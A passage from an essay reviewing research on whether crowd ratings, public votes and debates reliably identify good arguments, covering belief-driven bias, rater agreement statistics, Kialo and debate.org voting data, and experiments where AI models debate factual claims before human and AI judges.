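If the belief effect came from carelessness, a website could reduce it by recruiting more careful raters or asking everyone to be fair. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) ran two studies with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. Participants rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The researchers took the arguments from political groups and edited them to be similar in length and complexity. To encourage fair ratings, they repeatedly told participants to set their feelings aside, and said that participants would have to explain the controversy to other students afterwards.

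Participants rated the arguments for their own side as stronger even though they had been told to be fair. The effect was clearest among those who felt most strongly and those who knew most about politics. Taber and Lodge had predicted this, reasoning that knowledgeable people can think of more objections to arguments they dislike. Because everyone was told to be fair, the studies don't show whether the effect would have been larger without that instruction.

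In another part of the studies, participants chose which arguments to read from a board that showed only each argument's source, and they tended to choose sources on their own side. Visitors to a debate site can also choose what to read. If people rated only the arguments they agreed with, the belief effect in the model would add the same amount to every argument's average rating and would no longer distort the ranking. But a site that ranks arguments by number of upvotes would still favour the larger camp, because more people would vote for its arguments.

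Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, give a more favourable picture of careful thinkers. They asked 1,325 Finns to rate, from one to five, how well justified 50 fallacious arguments were. The arguments were about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. One was that the world should not use more nuclear power because splitting atomic nuclei by force is unnatural. Participants rated the fallacies 2.63 on average when they agreed with the conclusion and 1.98 when they disagreed.

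Participants also completed tests of scientific reasoning and thinking style. Those who relied less on intuition and did better at scientific reasoning gave the fallacies lower ratings, mostly when the fallacies supported their own views. Nearly everyone gave the other fallacies low ratings, which left less room for a difference. On average, attitudes to the topic explained 21.0% of the variation in ratings, while thinking styles and scientific reasoning explained another 7.4%. This comparison slightly favors attitudes, because the analysis entered them first and so attributed any overlap to them. The measure also counted only the fallacies, so a rater who gave every argument a low rating would have done well on it.

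Psychologists measure actively open-minded thinking with a questionnaire that covers, for instance, whether people should take account of evidence against their beliefs. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, describe a paradox in 25 years of research on this trait. People who score high are just as prone as low scorers to favour their own side when they judge arguments, even though they do better on many tests of reasoning and are less superstitious.

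The Finnish results fit this better than they first appear to, because open-minded participants gave lower ratings to fallacies on both sides by similar amounts, which changed the gap between the sides little. The gap was smaller among participants with better scientific reasoning, because they gave lower ratings mainly to fallacies on their own side. A crowd of open-minded people might therefore be harder to fool with bad arguments but still favour the majority's arguments over the minority's.

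The evidence on intellectual humility is mixed. Leary, Diebels and colleagues found that humbler people were more attuned to the strength of persuasive arguments, but according to Marin and colleagues, the text they read was an essay in favour of dental flossing, a topic on which few readers have a side to defend. Montez and Harwood found a similar advantage with political arguments, but it was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for other factors. *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias* (Dolan, 2022) describes research by Shauna Bowes that found less political bias among humbler people.

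Screening out biased raters would be difficult. Stanovich and Toplak report that people who strongly favour their own side on one issue don't tend to do so on others, though issues differ reliably in how much bias they provoke. They suggest that the bias is strongest for convictions, meaning beliefs that people are emotionally committed to and that facts alone can't settle, such as whether a country spends too much on health care. A rater's record on school funding may therefore be a poor guide to how fairly she will judge arguments about AI.

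### Rating an argument low and being moved by it

These findings don't mean that people ignore evidence against their side. In *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (2025), Jin Woo Kim, a communication researcher at Kookmin University, tested whether they do in two experiments with a total of 6,020 Americans. In the first, he gave 1,514 of them either an unrelated text or an article arguing that the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, was speeding up or slowing down the growth of health costs. Versions of the articles with strong evidence described noticeable national differences, while those with weak evidence used smaller differences, local figures or statistics of doubtful relevance.

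Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the article's position, even when it went against their party's, and they moved further when the evidence was stronger. On average, the articles narrowed the gap between the parties' attitudes to the law by about four percentage points. The changes had mostly faded when Kim asked them again, about 80 days later, but the effects of unwelcome articles faded no faster than those of welcome ones.

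These results are compatible with the belief effect because ratings don't measure how much readers change their minds. In the earlier example of an argument that triples the odds of its conclusion, the sceptic would probably still call the argument unconvincing because she thinks its conclusion is false. Yet her confidence rises by 15 points, from 10% to 25%, while the supporter's rises by only 6. A site that collected their ratings would record a high rating from the supporter and a low one from the sceptic, but would miss the sceptic's larger change of mind.

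A reader can also object to an argument and still accept its facts. A Democrat who reads that premiums rose by 10% under the law might rate the article lower for leaving out that the law also gave more people insurance. She could still think worse of the law's effect on costs than she did before.

Kim also cautions that people in the older experiments may have rejected arguments because of their values rather than to protect their party's position. For example, one of Taber and Lodge's arguments against gun control was that handgun accidents had killed fewer than 15 children under six, a tiny share of accidental deaths at that age. Someone might reject this because she cares more about those children than about the right to own a gun. Kim avoided this problem by using articles only about health costs, which Democrats and Republicans considered equally important.

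The second experiment, with 4,506 participants, added hostility. Some participants first did a task designed to make them more antagonistic towards the other party, and some read articles that contained insults. Under these conditions, people became less receptive to unwelcome information and more receptive to welcome information, so the parties disagreed more after reading the same facts. Kim points out that Taber and Lodge had deliberately chosen arguments that would provoke strong feelings, which may be why their participants seemed so much more closed-minded. In exploratory analyses in *The partisan penalty*, the penalty was also larger when disagreement made people angry and smaller when they felt warmly towards the other party. This suggests that moderators might make ratings somewhat more accurate by removing insults, although Kim measured opinions, not ratings.

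### How public votes differ from these experiments

Several laboratories have found the basic belief effect using different materials, but there is less evidence for the 3 to 1 ratio. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only one replication of the *Cognition* study, the 2024 experiment by the same laboratory, in which the ratio was smaller.

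Most participants in the recent American experiments came from Prolific and Mechanical Turk, websites that pay people to take part in research, and they rated arguments the researchers gave them. Voters on a public site choose to take part, and many of them probably care a great deal about the subject. Since people with strong opinions show larger belief effects, a public vote may be more distorted than the experiments suggest.

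People's beliefs may bias their ratings less on unfamiliar topics. The two issues on which Edwards and Smith found no significant belief effect, the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, were among those the students felt they knew least about. Many questions about AI policy are at least as obscure. People with no firm opinion on how to audit a model's training data have little reason to rate either side's arguments lower, though they may also be unable to tell which premises are true.

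The texts were also short. Those in the 2024 experiment were all 75 words long, about the length of a claim on Kialo but much shorter than a LessWrong post. Readers may miss a contradiction more easily in a longer argument, and opponents have more places to look for a fault.

Finally, the participants rated arguments without seeing anyone else's ratings, so herding played no part.

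## Ratings compared with expert scores, changed minds and correct answers

The experiments above used arguments that researchers had deliberately made good or bad. The quality of arguments on real websites isn't known in advance, so researchers compare crowd ratings with expert scores, changed minds and correct answers. Expert scores cover the widest range of arguments, but experts disagree with one another, which limits how closely any crowd's ratings could match their scores.

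### Measuring agreement between raters

Two raters who approve most of what they read will often agree by chance. Suppose Ann and Ben read the same 100 arguments and each approve 70. They both approve 55 and both reject 15, so they agree on 70. If each had picked 70 at random, they would both have approved about 49 (0.7 × 0.7 of the total) and both rejected about 9 (0.3 × 0.3), for about 58 agreements. Kappa, a standard measure of rater agreement, divides the agreements beyond chance by the most there could have been beyond chance, which gives (70 − 58) / (100 − 58), or about 0.29. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

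Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but works with many raters and missing scores, and it can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters score four arguments from 1 to 3, giving the pairs 1 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 3. The squared difference averages 0.5 within these pairs and 1.71 across all possible pairs of the eight scores. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.71, or about 0.71.

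Real raters of argument quality usually do much worse. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes 30,497 arguments of up to 210 characters that IBM collected on 71 controversial topics. Ten crowd workers read each argument and marked which side it was on and whether, regardless of their own opinion, they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech. Kappa averaged 0.12 for the recommendations and 0.83 for the sides. With a kappa of 0.12, Ann and Ben would agree on 63 out of 100 arguments, only five more than by chance.

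The high agreement on sides suggests that the workers read and understood the arguments. Screening probably helped, because IBM removed workers who failed more than a fifth of the hidden test questions about which side an argument was on. IBM could not have tested workers on quality in the same way without first deciding the right answers itself.

### Experts, students and crowd workers

Two smaller collections allow a direct comparison between kinds of rater. Three experts scored the 320 online debate arguments in the Dagstuhl collection for the 2017 scheme, and students and crowd workers later scored the same arguments. Experts and crowd workers both scored some of the 5,285 texts in the GAQ collection, which Lauscher and Ng's team built from debate forums, question-and-answer pages and restaurant reviews. Romberg and colleagues calculated alpha within and between these groups, using every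 available rater.

| Raters | Dagstuhl, cogency | Dagstuhl, overall quality | GAQ, cogency | GAQ, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Students | 0.23 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Crowd workers | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Experts and students together | 0.11 | 0.13 | – | – |
| Experts and crowd workers together | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The experts had helped to develop the scheme and agreed most, but even on the Dagstuhl arguments their agreement was less than halfway from chance to perfect.

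Selecting which ratings to keep can make raters appear to agree more than they do. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, who recruited the students, report an alpha of 0.41 for the students' scores on overall quality, nearly the same as the experts'. But for the 163 arguments with more than three student ratings, they kept only the three that agreed best. Romberg and colleagues included all the ratings and found an alpha of 0.23.

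The students agreed with one another more than the crowd workers did, but the crowd's ratings were closer to the experts'. On the three-point scale for overall quality, the crowd's average typically differed from the experts' by 0.43 points, and the students' average by 0.69. The crowd's averages followed the same general trend as the experts', while the students' averages were almost unrelated to them. This may be partly because each argument had ten crowd ratings but sometimes only three student ratings, so the crowd's averages were less noisy. The students also gave high scores more often than the experts did, which fits their more lenient instructions.

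Crowd ratings seem to match expert scores better when the guidelines are simpler. Lauscher and colleagues gave crowd workers simplified guidelines for rating 200 of the Dagstuhl arguments and averaged ten votes on each. The averages agreed with the expert scores at an alpha of 0.55 for overall quality and 0.46 for cogency. An earlier crowd study of the same arguments had reached 0.43 and 0.27.

In Lauscher and colleagues' own GAQ texts, agreement between average crowd and expert ratings varied by source. For overall quality, it was 0.53 on question-and-answer pages, 0.33 on restaurant reviews and 0.19 on debate forums. For cogency on debate forums, it was 0.14. The forums included ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind, so they resemble public debates about AI more than restaurant reviews do. The researchers noticed that raters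 often disagreed about sarcasm and rhetorical questions.

Something other than the debate format must also affect how closely the crowd matches the experts, since the Dagstuhl arguments come from an online debate site too. One cause may be disagreement among the experts, who agreed with one another less on the GAQ texts than on the Dagstuhl ones. A crowd can't closely match scores that change with the choice of expert, so low agreement between crowd and experts is weaker evidence against the crowd than it looks.

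### Why a stable average can still be wrong

An average rating can be stable even when individual raters hardly agree. If the scores of two single raters have a correlation of r, then by the Spearman–Brown formula the averages of two separate groups of n raters should have a correlation of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). Using IBM's kappa of 0.12 as r gives 0.41 for groups of 5, 0.93 for groups of 100 and 0.99 for groups of 1,000. Gretz and colleagues tested this for groups of 5 by splitting each argument's ten votes in half, and found a correlation of 0.42.

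If a site has a thousand voters per argument, another thousand like them would therefore probably produce almost the same ranking, even if any two voters agreed only slightly more often than chance. But the formula shows only that the voters have something in common, which could be an ability to recognize good reasons, a dislike of bad spelling, or an opinion on the topic that most of them hold.

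IBM's scores seem to reflect several of these. One of the lowest, 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, went to "we should subsidize student loans for reach excelent education", which is both badly written and thin. Gretz and colleagues had three experts judge 100 arguments on ten of the dimensions in the 2017 scheme, without telling them how the crowd had voted. Arguments with higher crowd scores did better on all ten. The gap between the top fifth and the bottom fifth was widest for whether the argument helps to settle the issue (0.72 points on a three-point scale) and whether it persuades (0.64). The crowd had judged what would work in a speech, so it makes sense that the gap for persuasion was among the widest.

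Small differences in these scores are unreliable. Gretz and colleagues showed pairs of arguments for the same side to new panels of seven people, and set aside pairs on which the panel was too divided. When the original scores were within 0.25 of each other, the new panels preferred the higher-scoring argument only 66% of the time. The figure rose to 90% for gaps between 0.5 and 0.75. The new panels came from the same pool of workers, though, so they would have repeated any bias the pool shared.

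An AI model's scores can be extremely consistent without being valid. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had two models from 2023, Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, score the Dagstuhl arguments at least three times each. When PaLM 2 gave scores without explanations, agreement between its runs had an alpha of 0.98 or higher, compared with 0.40 between the experts. They treat each run as a separate rater, but repeated runs of one model are more like one person answering the same question several times.

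Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared the models with people using only arguments on which all three human raters had given the same score. PaLM 2's agreement with people was mostly moderate and never exceeded 0.71. GPT-3.5's scores systematically disagreed with the experts' on whether an argument's reasons are enough to support its conclusion, which is central to argument quality. Adding one PaLM 2 score to the three experts' scores lowered overall agreement from 0.40 to 0.37, but adding five raised it to 0.50. The rise probably comes mostly from PaLM 2's scores agreeing with each other, though the researchers count it as a benefit of using the model. Current models are far more capable, but agreement among a newer model's own scores would be no better evidence that those scores were right.

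### Length and style

Longer arguments tend to get higher scores. The correlation between length and score was only about 0.21 in IBM's collection, but the arguments there were all very short. In the GAQ collection, where texts ran from 70 to 200 words, the correlation was between 0.34 and 0.44, depending on the type of text and the dimension scored. Length would account for about 4% of the variation in scores at a correlation of 0.21, and about 19% at 0.44.

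These correlations don't show that padding raises ratings, because a longer text may also include a second reason or a reply to an objection. Testing the effect of padding would take an experiment that added words without adding reasons. The GAQ correlations also use scores that average expert and crowd ratings, so they don't show that crowds like length more than experts do. Style can also sway judges, regardless of an argument's content.

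### Whether highly rated messages change minds

Someone who votes for an argument could be predicting that it will persuade people. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (2025) distinguishes "quality", the average of crowd scores, from "persuasiveness", whether an argument changed a particular person's mind in a discussion.

Health campaigns have long chosen messages by asking people how persuasive they find them. An agency may, for example, test several versions of an anti-smoking advert this way and run the one with the highest rating. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, tested this method in a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages whose actual effects researchers had also measured. The message with the higher rating was the more persuasive one 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average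 correlation between messages' rank by rating and their rank by actual persuasion was −0.05.

The opposite view rests on a meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007). It found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived and actual persuasiveness across 40 cases, and concluded that ratings are useful for testing messages. O'Keefe replies that this correlation compares people, whereas an agency needs to compare messages. An invented example with six readers shows how the two comparisons can give different results. Three people read leaflet A and three read leaflet B. Each rates the leaflet out of 6, and a researcher measures how many points their opinion moves.

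| | Readers' ratings | Movement of the same readers | Average rating | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet A | 6, 4, 2 | 5, 3, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Leaflet B | 5, 3, 1 | 6, 4, 2 | 3 | 4 |

Across the six readers, ratings and movement have a correlation of 0.83, but an agency that chose the leaflet with the higher average rating would choose the less persuasive one.

O'Keefe suggests that ratings may reflect the reader more than the message. A smoker who has already set a date to quit tends to find anti-smoking adverts persuasive, and is also more likely to quit, even if the adverts have no effect on her. This resembles the belief effect, and it would make ratings correlate with quitting across people without helping anyone choose an advert. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* describes an ongoing debate about how well ratings identify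 effective messages.

The poor record of ratings may also be partly due to how little the messages differ in persuasiveness. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices about how to present a message, such as whether to tell a story or to mention the other side. The typical effect was a correlation of only about 0.10, and the option that was better on average was not reliably better in a new case. If two adverts differ this little, nobody could be expected to pick the more persuasive one often. Ratings might do better at separating a sound argument from a hopeless one.

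### Whether better arguments change minds

Sound arguments persuade somewhat more than weak ones when readers have no strong view of the conclusion. In one experiment, 237 Americans and 231 Britons read claims that people in a pretest had rated neither probable nor improbable. One claim was that computer games improve people's sense of direction. The strong statistical evidence for it was a study of 314 people in which 78% improved, and the weak evidence was a study of 46 people in which 35% did. Other readers saw the claim endorsed by a professor of either game research or linguistics.

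Compared with no evidence, strong evidence raised acceptance by 0.32 points on a five-point scale and weak evidence by 0.15. The difference was clear among the British participants but not statistically significant among the Americans. A meta-analysis of these and earlier results, with 5,052 participants in total, found a small average correlation of 0.20 between the quality of the evidence and acceptance of the claim. If one person reads the strong version and another reads the weak one, the first will be more convinced roughly 60% of the time. Quality may matter even less in a debate where people already have firm views.

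Results from real discussions are similar. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) tried to predict which ChangeMyView arguments had persuaded people by mapping how the points in a discussion supported or attacked one another. The best version had a 56% chance of ranking a persuasive case above an unpersuasive one, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving stronger arguments more weight at the start made no consistent difference.

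*Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports more encouraging results for live discussion. In the deliberations it analysed, opinions shifted more where participants had expressed more support, and this link was stronger when they had justified their views well. The link also held among people who only listened, so it did not come only from speakers announcing changes they had already made. The analysis found no such role for an argument's novelty. These results are associations, and groups that give better reasons may also differ in other ways.

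How far an argument moves people also depends on who reads it. Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, measured how far people's views moved after they read either an exchange from an online forum or a balanced summary by professional writers. People who began near the middle moved about a fifth further than those with extreme views. The summaries moved people more than the forum exchanges did. Factual and emotional exchanges moved people about equally overall, but more conscientious readers responded more to emotional ones. A count of changed minds could therefore rank the same two arguments differently on two websites just because the sites attract different people.

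### Questions with correct answers

Two studies had AI models argue about questions of fact, so the researchers could check whether people reached the correct answer. This design comes from research on how humans could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. If two systems argue for opposite answers, each can strengthen its case by exposing the other's mistakes.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 121 claims about COVID-19 that scientific papers could confirm or refute. They recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each judge first said whether a claim was true. In some sessions, two copies of the model GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which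 was right half the time. The judge then answered again.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics and 507 human judges. They arranged for about half the judges in each condition to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each judge then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and could use up to 100 words per turn.

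| Setting | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, majority vote of several judges after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Carro and colleagues, the same with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

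In both studies, people became more accurate after hearing two sides but not after hearing one. In the COVID-19 study, accuracy rose by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The advantage over hearing a single adviser was 15 points for the mainstream judges, but for the sceptics it was under 5 points and could have been chance.

In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised judges' accuracy by 16 points, but only from below the 50% expected from guessing to somewhat above it. These judges also started about ten points below the group with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. An advantage of the study is that each judge saw only one debate, whereas Rahman and colleagues drew their 896 sessions from just 68 people.

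In the COVID-19 study's single-adviser sessions, judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the adviser was right. Judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer 51% of the time when the adviser was wrong. Correct cases were therefore more persuasive than incorrect ones, but accuracy still fell slightly overall because more judges started out right than wrong. A visitor who votes on one argument without opening the replies is in much the same position as these judges.

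In Carro and colleagues' study, letting people discuss their answers after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Combining separate votes worked at least as well. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Self-declared expertise may be a less useful guide than confidence to who is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who said they had more experience of physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at first, but they were no harder to talk out of them.

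AI judges gave mixed results. In the COVID-19 study, models given personas with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than the human judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been due to chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%.

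Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, as the theory of shared errors would predict for copies of one model. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models and backgrounds from 58% to 64%. It did not improve panels of identical judges, where judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

### Arguments about values

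By all three standards, people can tell better arguments from worse ones to some extent. Crowd averages partly follow expert scores, strong evidence persuades a little more than weak evidence, and advisers persuade more when they are right. But the same argument can do well by one standard and badly by another. In the COVID-19 study, advisers who were wrong changed the minds of half the people they advised who had started out correct, so their arguments were often persuasive but led people away from the right answer.

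The standards differ most over arguments about values. For example, someone might argue that a hospital should not let an AI system decide who receives a donated kidney, because a patient who is not chosen deserves an explanation from someone accountable for the decision. An opponent might reply that the system would save more lives.

Experts could judge whether the reason is relevant and whether the argument addresses the reply about saving lives. But they have no special authority on how many lives an explanation is worth, so two experts could disagree about whether the reason is strong enough without either making a mistake. Counting changed minds would measure how persuasive the argument is rather than how good it is, since a photograph of a grieving family might persuade more people.

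Ratings can be checked against correct answers only for the factual parts of this argument, such as whether the system would save more lives and whether hospital committees now give patients a proper explanation. A crowd could get all those facts right and still disagree about which consideration matters more. Success in judging COVID-19 claims also wouldn't show that the same crowd could judge this argument fairly. Debate can help people with factual questions because one side can point to evidence that the other is wrong, but here both sides could have their facts right.

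## Voting records from pro/con and discussion sites

Voting records from public sites cover far more arguments than the experiments above. But nobody controlled who voted or what they read, so it is harder to tell why people voted as they did.

### How voting works on Kialo

A Kialo discussion starts with a thesis, such as "Governments should tell people when software has scored their applications". Users add claims for or against the thesis beneath it, then claims for or against those claims, forming a tree. Each added claim is a reason and the claim above it is the conclusion, so a vote on a claim is in effect a vote on an argument.

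*GraphNLI* (2022) describes a copy of the site from January 2020 with 1,560 discussions. The average discussion had 204 claims, but half had 68 or fewer. In most discussions, between 40% and 60% of the claims supported the claim above them. Even where the claims were balanced, the voters could have been mostly on one side.

Kialo Edu's *About Voting*, a help page for the site's classroom version, explains the impact vote. Users are asked to put aside personal biases and rate a claim from 0 to 4 according to how true or convincing it is and how relevant it is to the claim directly above. These criteria are two of the three parts of cogency. The instructions leave out the third, whether the reasons are enough to support the conclusion, but the impact vote is still closer to a rating of argument quality than an ordinary upvote is.

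The page sums up the vote as "Impact = Veracity + Relevance". Taken literally, a claim that is certainly true but completely irrelevant would get half marks. But the page also says that irrelevant claims have little impact, which fits multiplication better than addition, so users have to work out for themselves how to combine veracity and relevance.

Some users may be rating their agreement with an argument rather than its impact. In *Revolutionizing Teaching and Research with a Structured Debate Platform*, Chaudoin, Shapiro and Tingley (2017), three political scientists who used the site in teaching, describe voting as a way to "indicate agreement or disagreement" with an argument. If they understood the vote that way, many casual visitors probably do too.

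One voting aid could encourage the belief effect. Kialo Edu's Guided Voting mode takes users through the claims one by one and hides other people's votes, which are visible by default. It also asks users to review apparent inconsistencies, such as high ratings for both a claim and an objection to it. But a voter can consistently think that an objection is strong and that the claim still holds. If she lowers her rating of the objection to clear the warning, her vote will reflect the objection's quality less and her own side of the debate more.

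### How far Kialo voters agree

*The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact* (Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie, 2020) is the largest published analysis of impact votes. It covers 47,219 claims on 741 topics, with 241,884 votes. Voters chose one of the top two ratings 46% of the time and one of the bottom two 29% of the time.

About 59% of the claims had fewer than three votes, and only 255 had 50 or more. For the 15,017 claims with at least five votes, Durmus and colleagues measured agreement as the share of votes that went to each claim's most popular rating. They repeated this after merging the top two ratings and the bottom two, which left three.

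| Share of votes on the most popular step | Claims, five steps | Claims, three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 7,304 (49%) | 10,848 (72%) |
| Over 60% | 4,329 (29%) | 7,386 (49%) |
| Over 70% | 2,195 (15%) | 4,412 (29%) |
| Over 80% | 840 (6%) | 2,068 (14%) |

Durmus and colleagues suggest that voters may have trouble telling neighbouring steps apart, such as high and very high impact. But merging steps also makes chance agreement more likely. If ten people voted at random, in the proportions found across these claims, more than 60% of them would choose the same step about 1% of the time with five steps and about 12% of the time with three. Real voters agree more often than that, but they still disagree about most claims.

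Voters could rate the same claim differently because they hold opposite beliefs or because of ordinary noise. For example, in a discussion of whether torture is an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners, one claim received 90 votes, and the most popular rating, "no impact", got only 30 of them. The vote count doesn't show whether the other 60 voters were on the other side of the debate.

### The same claim in two places

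Durmus and colleagues noticed that a claim could get different ratings in different parts of a tree. This makes sense if people vote on how well a claim supports or undermines the one above it. For example, the claim that scoring software makes mistakes is a good reason to tell applicants about the software, because they may need to appeal, but it is a poor objection to the claim that software works faster than officials.

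They give no count of such cases. Their main evidence comes from testing how well a language model could predict whether voters would rate a claim's impact as low, medium or high. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The model scored 51.5 when given only the claim and 56.0 when also given the three claims before it on the same branch. Adding only the claim directly above gave 54.0, which was not a significant improvement.

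A simpler model that used only the votes on the parent claim, and no text, scored 46.6. Claims tended to get high ratings when their parent claims did. This may be because careful users prefer to extend the best branches, or because voters who like a branch rate everything in it highly.

Durmus and colleagues also left out the most disputed claims by using only the 7,386 on which more than 60% of voters had agreed. If the belief effect divides voters into camps, it should be strongest among the excluded claims.

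Their data don't record what the voters believed, so they can't separate quality from agreement. Kialo may be able to. Its voting bars show the average of all votes by default, according to Kialo Edu's *Understanding Perspectives*, but the classroom version, Kialo Edu, also lets teachers view the votes of a thesis's supporters and opponents separately. If the main site published its votes this way, researchers could check whether both camps ranked the arguments on each side in the same order.

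Other pro/con sites have linked votes to opinions. *Supporting Reflective Public Thought with ConsiderIt* describes one that can show which points people with each stance on an issue chose, and which points were chosen by people with different stances.

### Ideology and votes on debate.org

Debate.org, which has since closed, hosted written debates between two users over up to five rounds. Voters said which debater had made the more convincing arguments, used the more reliable sources, behaved better and written more correctly. They also gave their own view of the issue before and after the debate. Many had filled in a profile with their politics, their religion and their position on issues such as abortion. Kialo's published votes lack this kind of information.

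*Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) uses data from 67,315 debates and 198,759 votes. It compares predicting a vote from the voter's beliefs, such as whether she shared a debater's ideology, with predicting it from the language of the debate, including its length, politeness, questions and references to evidence.

They made the comparison for two outcomes. For debates between a liberal and a conservative, they predicted which debater would get more points from each liberal or conservative voter. The voter's judgment of whose arguments were more convincing counted most towards the points. For debates between an atheist and a Christian, they looked only at atheist and Christian voters who had changed their minds, and predicted which debater had persuaded them.

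| Debates and outcome | Always guessing the more common result | Voter's beliefs | Language | Both | Most that language could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, more points | 50.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| All topics, more points | 51.8% | 74.0% | 56.9% | 75.2% | 74.5% |
| Religion, changed the voter's mind | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% | 92.9% |
| All topics, changed the voter's mind | 57.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 65.7% | 95.8% |

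In the politics debates, about four in five voters gave more points to the debater who shared their ideology. Argument quality may have mattered more than the low score for language suggests, because counting questions and polite phrases is a crude way to measure quality.

The last column of the table gives a better comparison. Everyone who votes on a debate reads the same text, so a prediction based on language has to be the same for all of them. Because voters disagreed, even the best single prediction for each politics debate would have matched only 75.4% of the votes. Predictions based on voters' ideology alone matched 80.4%, so they were more accurate than any prediction based on the text alone could have been.

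Partisanship may explain part of this, since voters could look at the debaters' profiles. Voters also gave points for conduct and spelling, and may have favoured their own side there too.

Beliefs and language predicted equally well who had changed voters' minds in debates about religion. Perhaps people who change their minds pay more attention to what the debaters write. But these rows differ from the first two in both ideology and outcome, so we can't tell from the table whether that is the reason.

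Voters on debate.org also often disagreed about who had argued better. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) examined 833 of the site's political debates and found that a single voter matched the majority's answer 60.7% of the time when asked who had made the more convincing arguments. Random guessing among the three possible answers (either debater or a tie) would be right a third of the time. A 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the majority about as often as a single voter did.

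### Separating general appeal from appeal to one side

If the same people vote on many debates, a statistical model can estimate how much an argument appeals to everyone and how much it appeals to one camp. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, adapted a method that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. In simplified form, their model is:

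chance of winning a vote = σ(voter's position × argument's slant + general appeal)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Suppose liberals have a position of +1 and conservatives −1. A good conservative argument with a slant of −1 and a general appeal of +0.5 wins votes from 82% of conservatives and 38% of liberals. A bad liberal argument with a slant of +1 and a general appeal of −0.5 wins votes from 62% of liberals and 18% of conservatives. If four fifths of the voters are liberal, the bad argument wins 53% of the votes and the good one 47%. The model can still assign the conservative argument more general appeal, because it accounts for liberals' tendency to vote for liberal arguments.

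Kornilova and colleagues fitted the model to about 60,000 votes by 1,131 debate.org users, each of whom had voted on at least ten debates. It predicted 62.6% of the votes correctly, compared with 60.4% when they removed general appeal. So some arguments appealed to both camps more than others, but accounting for this improved the predictions only slightly. The model didn't use the voters' profiles, but the positions it inferred from their votes clearly separated liberals from conservatives.

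General appeal may partly reflect argument quality. One of its strongest predictors was the quality score given to a debater's best sentence by a program trained on IBM's crowd-rated arguments. Arguments with many exclamation marks had less general appeal. However, the results were contradictory when the researchers applied the same quality scores to *New York Times* editorials. Voters of all political views may also like the same style or be misled by the same mistake, and the model would count either as general appeal.

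### Marks from the person who was persuaded

On ChangeMyView, people who change their minds award a mark, called a delta, to the comment that persuaded them. Deltas therefore largely avoid the usual belief effect, whereas upvotes may come from people who already agreed with the comment.

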